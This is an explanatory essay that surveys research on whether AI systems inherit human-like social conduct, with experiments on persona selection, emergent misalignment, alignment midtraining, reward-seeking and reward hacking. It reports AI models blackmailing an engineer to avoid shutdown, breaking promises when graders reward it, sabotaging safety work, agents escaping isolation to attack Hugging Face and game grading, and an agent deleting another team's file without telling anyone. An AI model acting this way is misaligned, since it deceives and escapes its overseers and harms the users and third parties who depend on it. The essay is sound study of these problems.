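Small experiments can at least show what reinforcement learning produces without an added social reward. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based their experiment on monkeys that share food through a mesh. Only one of the two simulated agents has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent has a 10 percent chance of becoming hungry at each step unless it gets food, and the trial ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

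Yoshida and Man gave each agent a "drive", a number that measures how far it is from a healthy state, and rewarded the first agent for reducing its drive. The drive is about 0.05 for a well-fed agent and 3.0 for a hungry one. In some versions, the partner's drive also counted:

*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)

A well-fed agent that passes food to a hungry partner risks becoming hungry itself, an expected loss of about 0.3 in the next step. If the agent cares only about its own drive, it gets nothing in return. With the extra term, feeding the partner also lowers the agent's total drive by about 1.5, so sharing is clearly worthwhile.

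The agents kept both themselves and their partners fed when the partner's state entered their reward. Without that term, they rarely shared food, even when they could see exactly how hungry the partner was. In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food along a corridor and work out the partner's hunger from its outward expressions. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner, about 2,100 when the partner's state entered its reward, and at least 2,600 when it had both.

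Knowing another's needs didn't by itself make these agents help. Byrnes would predict this, and Soares told Pope the same about AI systems that understand people. But it would have been surprising if knowledge alone had been enough, because the agents started from random connections, learned from no human behavior and had no future favors to gain. The result is therefore weak evidence about a system that has already learned to imitate kind people.

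The agents in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did start from human behavior. Yang and colleagues recorded 96 people playing a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach a crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses points for changing speed and gains 50 for crossing first. In a collision, the car's player ends with minus 100 points and the pedestrian's with minus 150.

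Yang and colleagues trained a small network to imitate these players, then trained two copies of it further by reinforcement learning. They rewarded one copy only for its own performance, and the other also for the two players' joint welfare, a predictable outcome and a balance between pushing ahead and yielding. The estimated chance of a collision settled at around 15 percent for the first copy and 5 percent for the second. Against a range of opponents, the first copy scored fairly well for itself, but largely at its opponents' expense. The second had the highest scores of any strategy, both for itself and for the two players together.

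So starting from human imitation did not stop an agent from becoming pushy when only its own score counted. Yang and colleagues also doubled the weight on likely collisions for the second copy, which may explain part of the difference. The added terms taught the second copy useful good manners in traffic, but it also did better for itself by following these norms, so it gave nothing up overall. Prosociality in the stricter sense includes helping others at some loss to oneself.

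### Obstacles to copying human drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that adding only Sympathy Reward to an AI system, much as Yoshida and Man did, would go badly. A powerful agent whose only goal is for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In people, Approval Reward works against this, because we also want to respect what others want and to be the kind of person who does. Byrnes would therefore include both rewards and leave out the two for enemies. But nobody knows how much Sympathy Reward to include. Too much would still lead to the heroin drips, and too little would have no effect.

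The programmers would also need three things that nobody has built in a suitable form. First, the machine would need concepts of human emotions that its reward function can locate, even though these would form during learning, in places no programmer could predict. Second, it would have to use those concepts when it thinks about people. Third, those thoughts would have to trigger the rewards. Byrnes suggests letting the machine watch a lot of YouTube so that it develops sympathy, and having it talk with selected people whose approval it would come to want.

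A machine that wants a particular person's approval may learn to seem honest without being honest, because that person expressed approval every time it was rewarded, but it wasn't honest every time. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is also easier to learn. He prefers to begin with something the machine enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then to take pride in being one. Similarly, a machine that hated being confused might come to admire clear and truthful people and take pride in being like them. Byrnes bases this partly on his own temperament, and says he is still hazy about how the brain does it.

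He also worries that a machine's pride in its virtues might gradually give way to its wishes about the future, and that the pride might not last once the machine has far more power than anyone who could disapprove.

Even if all this worked, the machine would still have to recognize whom to care about. Byrnes thinks people have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. These reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about whether to care about flies. A machine that cared about too few things might care as little about us as we do about bacteria, while one that cared about too many might spend resources on teddy bears that it could have spent on people. Byrnes leans toward tuning the detectors to humans alone, and leaving animals to benefit from whatever humans want for them.

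Good detectors would not entirely solve the problem, because people can change whom they feel for. Someone who finds another person's suffering painful can stop the pain by helping or by shutting that person out. Byrnes expects shutting out to become more tempting as the pain gets worse, just as a park visitor might pick up one piece of litter but walk away from a dumpster's worth. A machine with a strong Sympathy Reward could likewise stop feeling bad about us either by helping us or by shutting us out.

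## The case that AI systems inherit character from human writing

AI systems built from human writing may pick up human character along with grammar and arithmetic. This argument doesn't depend on innate social rewards or on any claim about minds in general. Even Byrnes accepts that today's models show some human-like social behavior because they are built from human writing.

### Which character would give this reply

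Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author with a huge cast of characters, or *personas*, including real people, fictional villains and chatbots. Developers then train the model on conversations between a user and "the Assistant". Under the persona selection model, this later training mostly determines what sort of character the Assistant is.

Every training example pairs a request with a reply, and raises the question of what sort of character would reply to that request in that way. Characters who probably would gain weight, and the others lose it:

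new weight ∝ old weight × chance that this character would give this reply

Suppose a user asks for some ordinary code, and the reply in the training data contains a security hole that it doesn't mention. With invented numbers for three possible Assistants, the update goes like this:

| Character | Weight at first | Chance of giving this reply | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
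| Honest expert | 97% | 0.1% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 72% | 98% |

Now suppose the user had asked for the same insecure code to show to a class. If the expert and the saboteur would each comply 90 percent of the time, and the careless programmer 60 percent, the expert's weight after one example is still about 98 percent, because writing the code on request is not a sign of malice.

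### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues had already run an experiment much like this one in 2025. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

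Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other paired the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned, which is what the persona selection model would predict.

The effect is real but limited. When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. The larger rise in deception makes sense if the model has taken on a character who hides flaws from users. But an earlier test found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open model. If training worked exactly like the table, 6,000 examples would also have made the saboteur nearly certain. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as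 only this kind of updating.

Another weakness is that the explanation came after the result. If the models had stayed decent, supporters of the persona selection model could have said that most people who write insecure code are merely careless, and counted that result in its favor too. The comparison sets partly address this objection, because the explanation only requires malice to be more common among people who slip in security holes unasked than among people who don't. In a stranger experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by putting the number of US states at 38. It would be harder to explain both this result and its opposite. Correct predictions made in advance would be more convincing than either experiment.

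### Asking for the bad behavior in advance

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the effect of the request as a training method. In a toy case, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Similarly, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples prevented most of the emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

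Tan and colleagues suggest that a trait is less surprising when the instruction already calls for it, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

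One experiment by Tan and colleagues fits the theory less well. They trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned too. In a person, such tastes are hardly evidence of malice. The network may associate perverse tastes with perverse morals because of the internet trolls in its training data, or something besides the selection of a character may be involved. Either way, traits that occur together in a model may not occur together in people.

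Training a model on bad behavior that users asked for also hides some of the resulting misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the same questions included phrases about preparing class materials, which resembled the training requests. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3 percent. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

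Marks and colleagues allow for this by describing the Assistant as a range of possible characters that can shift with the context. That makes their theory more accurate but less reassuring, since we trust decent people partly because a change of topic doesn't make them dangerous.

### The villain inside the network

Researchers can also look for characters inside a network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues did this at OpenAI with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and checked which features had become more active.

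Wang and colleagues found that many kinds of bad advice, when used as training data, made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. After training on wrong advice about cars, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. One feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity that they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding this pattern to ordinary GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on a kind of character the model had already learned. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior on their tests.

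Marks and colleagues cite similar evidence about the helpful Assistant. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant, which is represented close to helpful human professionals. This direction exists before post-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than any that post-training creates. If so, researchers would tend to miss the new patterns, and the evidence for the persona selection model would look stronger than it is.

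### Concepts that models learn early

Carlsmith finds some hope in the fact that language models learn the concepts of honesty and helpfulness before developers start rewarding them for good behavior. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't make people pursue genetic fitness because they lacked that concept.

Training tends to reuse what a network already contains, so a concept the network already has is more likely to become a basis for its motives. Marks and colleagues compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs instead of growing a new structure in each animal. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The model became broadly misaligned and sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. A score carries far less information than a written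 example of how to behave, so it is hard to see how a few scores could have specified such a character if the network hadn't already had one.

In Sam Marks's thumbs-up button example, a system that cares about people's happiness and one that cares about the button would get the same training scores. Whichever motive is easier to build from concepts the model already has is at an advantage. But people who will do anything for approval are familiar too, so the concepts a model learns early make its motives more likely to be recognizable to us, without making them much more likely to be good.

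Carlsmith accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. He also finds it quite plausible that models' motives would turn out to be strange if we really understood them. But he complains that people worried about AI often count evidence on only one side. If a chatbot's bad behavior in an unfamiliar situation counts as evidence that alignment is hard, its good behavior in other unfamiliar situations should count as evidence that alignment is easier. That seems fair, as long as we also consider how many kinds of unfamiliar situation have been tested.

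### Adding well-behaved AI systems to the training text

If models learn what AI systems are like from text, developers could try changing the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. The documents they added made up about 1 percent of the training text. They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose between two actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

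| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

After all the models had gone through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the ordinary one. This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act. It is weaker evidence about what a capable system would do, because choosing between two described actions is much easier than behaving well through a long task. Training on text about well-behaved AI also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. And after post-training,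 the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one, which simple imitation doesn't explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports more discouraging results. Researchers gave another model the same kind of documents during *midtraining*, a late stage of its initial training. The documents affected the model's behavior in situations close to those they described, but the effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic tests, whether the model had read about good or bad AI made no substantial difference.

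In a fictional test, some of Anthropic's models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through some later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think the original models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, because their safety training consisted mostly of chats and the test required them to act as agents. In a related test, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

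They also found that reasons mattered more than actions. When they trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations much like the tests, its misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. The persona selection model can explain this, because many kinds of characters might refuse to blackmail someone, but far fewer would explain thoughtfully why it's wrong.

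### When later training contradicts the story

Later training is often consistent with more than one character, and the text a model was trained on earlier can determine which one it develops. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values because they were trained on different documents beforehand. In a toy example, both models learned the same preferences among cheeses. One had been trained on documents that explained these preferences as valuing affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them as valuing American things. Each model then applied the value from its documents more widely.

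Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how firmly such a value takes hold. They trained a model on many documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules even when doing so reduces profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing ships for trading runs, in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. Afterwards, when the charter and profit favored different ships, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13 percent.

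The formula above predicts something like this apparent fragility. If two characters would choose the same ship, the choice doesn't help distinguish them, so thousands of such choices leave the earlier weights unchanged. But a few choices that only the profit-seeker would make can be strong enough evidence to outweigh everything the model has read.

What the model said about itself is harder to explain. After training on the 164 examples, it recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as before. Perhaps the training selected a hypocritical character, or perhaps what the model says about its character is partly separate from what determines its choices. In either case, the fact that a model has inherited a way of talking about its values is poor evidence that it has inherited the values themselves.

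Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning. The model followed those two rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model trained without the charter's text. Training on text about a good character therefore helps where developers give no examples, but not reliably.

### Villains, rare characters and ill-fitting roles

Human writing contains many bad characters that an AI system could take on. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought, which said it should be careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued the thought by naming the goal as making paperclips, a cliché of stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's post-training would encourage this goal.

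The Assistant is also not a person drawn at random from humanity. The starting weights depend on what people write about, and people write a lot more about murderers than about postal workers. Training then changes those weights. In the table, two examples raised the saboteur's weight from 1 percent, near the low estimate for psychopathy among adults, to 98 percent. Training can also favor a character more patient and honest than almost anyone alive. The lost wallets and public goods games therefore don't help much in predicting how the Assistant will behave. Its behavior depends on whether human writing contains a good enough character and whether developers manage to select it.

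Even a good human character may be the wrong one for an AI. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Other human traits, such as a fear of death or resentment at unpaid work, could be dangerous in an AI. Marks and colleagues would like an Assistant that is comfortable with being switched off or modified, lacking lasting memories, and having many copies. Very few fictional characters are like that, so the researchers see Claude's constitution partly as an attempt to write a new one.

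Training human traits out of an AI system could backfire. If developers teach a warm, human-like assistant to deny having any emotions, the network may learn to model the assistant as a character who hides emotions, and perhaps other things too. Marks and colleagues also recommend generally treating the assistant as if its welfare mattered, whether or not it does, because a human-like character who feels mistreated might want revenge.

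### Whether the persona is all there is

A good character protects people only if it determines the system's actions. Some people picture the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster with alien goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. The opposite view is that the network is more like an operating system or the laws of physics. It runs the simulation in which the Assistant acts but has no goals of its own.

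Some possibilities lie in between. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a dishonest Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know what happened, but the system as a whole still deceives its users. Developers who checked each character for dishonesty would find nothing wrong. The network could also simulate a whole story around the Assistant, in which a helpful hero gradually becomes corrupt.

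Marks and colleagues describe two small experiments that count against the extreme views. In one, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. An agent with steady goals behind the assistant character would presumably have shown some sign of them, but the model behaved much like one that had only been through pretraining.

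In the other experiment, a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means a harmless problem about dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water. The model has to continue the text from just before the user announces the result. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Before post-training, the model was typically close to even across many variants. A pure predictor should have stayed close to even, since the Assistant's wishes don't affect the user's coin. Either the Assistant's preferences influence other text that the network produces, or the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which.

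Marks and colleagues think their theory could stay about as useful as it is now or become much less so as training changes. Post-training may add little that is fundamentally new, which is one reason to expect the persona to explain most of a system's behavior. In one comparison, fewer than 1 percent of a model's features were specific to the post-trained version. But small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seem to learn some abilities from scratch, and much more post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. Companies scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't notice their theory becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave.

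## Whether reinforcement learning preserves inherited good conduct

Optimists and critics largely agree that language models pick up human-like conduct from text. They disagree about what happens to that conduct when developers then reward a model for getting results. Byrnes expects the model to lose its niceness and become ruthless, while Carlsmith hopes that training will mostly build on concepts and motives the model already has.

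### Two agents with the same score

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that negotiates deals by email and must keep the messages it handles confidential. Suppose developers train it on 1,000 negotiations and give it one point for each deal it closes. In 100 of them, the talks stall, and only leaking a private message would close the deal. A reviewer deducts five points for each leak they notice.

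This training could produce a discreet agent, which never leaks, or a grader-pleasing agent, which leaks whenever leaking would raise its score. For simplicity, we assume the grader-pleasing agent can always tell what the reviewer would notice.

| | Discreet agent | Grader-pleasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer would notice every leak | 900 points | 900 points |
| The reviewer would miss 10 of the leaks | 900 points | 910 points |
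| The reviewer would miss 10, but honestly reporting a failed negotiation also earns a point | 1,000 points | 1,000 points |

With a perfect reviewer, the two agents behave identically throughout training, so the scores can't favor either. Once customers are using them and nobody reads the transcripts, the discreet agent leaks nothing in the next 1,000 negotiations. If the grader-pleasing agent still treats a closed deal as worth a point, it leaks 100 times over the same number.

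An imperfect reviewer makes the problem worse, because an agent that tries to please the grader then scores slightly higher, and training reinforces its behavior. Rewarding honest reports of failure removes this advantage. Baum and colleagues use "goal pressure" to mean how strongly training rewards finishing the task, and they expect that reducing it would make violations rarer but never impossible.

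They also argue that a reward can only teach an agent to treat breaking a rule as a penalty to weigh against gains. In the example, a leak loses five points and gains one, so leaking isn't worthwhile. If a customer's deal were worth the equivalent of 50 points, an agent that weighs gains against losses would leak even with the reviewer watching. A person who takes confidentiality seriously doesn't weigh the two, because they don't see closing the deal as a reason to leak.

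Baum and colleagues claim that training gives no reason to expect anything better than a grader-pleaser and sometimes favors something worse, though they don't claim that every trained model is a grader-pleaser. They say little about a model that has already learned from human writing to keep confidences. They accept that the argument about penalties doesn't apply to training on written examples, which doesn't penalize violations. In the top row of the table, reinforcement learning gives such a model no reason to change. So how much inherited good conduct survives should depend on how often training resembles the middle row.

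People also learn rules from punishment that comes only when somebody notices a violation, yet they often follow those rules when nobody is watching. Byrnes attributes this to social rewards that respond even to the thought of cheating. Developers can try something similar by penalizing bad intentions in a model's written reasoning, but Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which the agent kept cheating and stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

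### Measuring the wish to please the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two kinds of agent apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. To measure this, they change that belief and check whether the behavior changes with it.

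Simply telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and blog posts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The two authorities had to conflict because a model that had read only about the grader's preferences might assume that users shared them and follow them for the users' sake.

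Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 at several stages of one training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
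| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

They found the same trend with trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model on average sided more with the grader as training went on. Its behavior changed comparatively little between training stages when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so it is unlikely that the later model had merely become more obedient to documents in general.

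The promise test mainly shows a change in the model's reason for behaving well, rather than a decline in honesty. Before reading any of the documents, even the early model broke its promise considerably more than 40 percent of the time, and the late model did so close to 87 percent of the time. By the late stage, the model was mostly honest if it thought honesty scored well and mostly dishonest otherwise. A customer would see no difference as long as the grader rewarded the right things and the model believed it was still being graded.

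These results come from a model without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that the public used, and they may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of it at Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its score.

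### When cheating spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, as the tomato-watering agent did with its bucket. Its effects may extend beyond the tasks that allow it. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking, its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

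*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers first gave models factual knowledge about ways to cheat, then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. The models reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in ways that earned them no points, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

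This looks like the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause, except that here the model found the bad behavior itself and a score reinforced it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the wider misbehavior with a similar remedy, a form of inoculation in which they asked for the bad behavior in advance.

That supports the argument from inheritance, since it again suggests that the damage depends on what sort of character the cheating implies. But developers can only inoculate against cheating they anticipate, and the researchers had made cheating easier for the models in the study by teaching them how to do it.

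### Which habits training makes common

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers have checked the framework on actual training runs, and they hope measurements will replace some of the verbal argument about which traits training favors.

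In one such verbal argument, *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each time a habit raises the score, it becomes 1 percent more common relative to habits that never help. Over 1,000 rounds on a single task, a trick that works only on that task and the general habit of working out what the grader rewards both become about 21,000 times more common. If the same 1,000 rounds are split evenly among 100 tasks, each trick helps in only ten rounds and becomes about 10 percent more common, while the general habit helps in all 1,000 and still becomes about 21,000 times more common.

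Honesty and care are also general habits, so variety should favor them over narrow tricks, as long as they score as well as pleasing the grader does. But variety can't favor one general habit over another if both always lead to the same action.

The model's starting character may determine which habits reinforcement learning strengthens. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a habit that is common at the start gets more chances to earn reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that the reward function evaluates only what the model tries. If a model has learned from human writing never to consider leaking a client's email, it won't try to, so training can't reinforce leaking.

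But a head start doesn't last long when the alternative keeps earning more reward. If leaking begins as one response in a thousand and its ratio to discretion grows by 1 percent each round, the two become equally common after about 700 rounds. Starting at one in a million only doubles that time. Inherited good conduct is therefore fairly safe where it earns as much reward as the alternatives or where the model never tries them, and much less safe where bad conduct consistently earns more.

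Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a family of motives that training favors about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Techniques like inoculation could make good motives score nearly as well as these in training.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning can strengthen good conduct. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations, across 12 fields, that called for these traits. The right answer might involve managing withdrawal from a medication safely, for example, or introducing a risky software update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the reply.

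They then trained two models with the same amount of computation. The first had only the usual reinforcement learning, while the second used the new conversations for 5 percent of its training. On 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, the second model did better on 44, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three. It also matched or beat the first model on every test of ability.

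In another version, the added conversations were only about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, which give a model an incentive to cheat, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where higher is better. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the original conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. So the benefit came from what they rewarded, not from the topics of the conversations.

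Some of the gain came with extra caution. The trained model refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment tests, while the other model refused 13.2 percent. The trained model also did better where neither refused. On the 16 tests drawn from real users' conversations, it scored higher on 14, but its average lead was only 3.6 points. This smaller gain is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

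The good conduct was also harder to undo. When the models were prompted to play a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with the added conversations fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained models to give bad medical advice and used a general test of misalignment to check whether the damage spread. The score fell by 0.08 for the model with the added conversations and by 0.36 for the comparison model, but the comparison model here had not had any reinforcement learning. A lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's conduct harder to change, which would be a problem if the conduct were bad.

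In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their practice conversations were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

These experiments answer part of Byrnes's worry that later learning will swamp the original character. Spending a twentieth of the training on character affected the model's behavior well beyond the situations that the character training covered. But the experiments don't show what kind of character the model had. A grader-pleasing model would also learn to act truthfully if the grader rewarded truthfulness, and would do well on many of the same tests. Højmark and colleagues published their method for telling the difference a month later.

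### A mathematical model of socialization

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on cybersecurity tasks in separate, supposedly isolated environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also found refusals, restraint, and help that brought the helper no benefit, so human-like decency evidently existed alongside attempts to game the grading system in the same group of agents.

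Brennan and colleagues ask how an environment shapes whether an agent finishes a task or follows a rule of conduct. In each generation of their model, all copies of an agent face the same choice at once. Copies that choose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. A single copy does best by always choosing the task. But if every copy does that, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards following the rule.

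If a share *p* of the copies choose the task, and each successful copy leaves *m* copies, the long-run growth factor per generation is

*m* × *p*^0.8 × (1 − *p*)^0.2

This comes to 0.50*m* when *p* is 0.5, 0.61*m* when *p* is 0.8 and 0.39*m* when *p* is 0.99. The best share is exactly 0.8, which matches how often the environment rewards the task.

An agent that gives the task and the rule fixed weights does worse, because a valuable enough task outweighs the rule even where people never reward breaking it. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about prices. An agent that keeps count of what gets rewarded in each situation learns the right proportions. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning *socialization* when people supply the rewards.

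Socialization can also wear off. Suppose an agent has seen the rule rewarded 90 times and the task 10 times, and chooses the task 10 percent of the time. If developers then put it in an environment that rewards only the task, it will choose the task 25 percent of the time after 20 rounds and 50 percent after 80. With ten times as much socialization beforehand, reaching 50 percent would take 800 rounds. But if the agent remembers only its last 100 experiences, it will reach 50 percent after about 45 rounds, however long its socialization lasted.

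The model supports both sides of the dispute. If the agent learned good conduct deeply, that conduct can last through much training that neither rewards nor penalizes it, but serious violations can begin long before the agent's usual behavior changes. A flat prohibition would prevent those early violations, but it can't adapt if the rule turns out to be mistaken.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because developers usually adjust one network instead of letting copies multiply and die, and Brennan and colleagues tested their ideas only on small networks. Matching the environment is also an odd standard for morality. If people reward breaking a rule one time in five, the ideal agent in this model breaks it one time in five. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed environment can socialize an agent toward bad conduct just as effectively.

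### Cheating rates from 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Companies have now trained many models in different ways, so one can compare how often these models cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of 20 models on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

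| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

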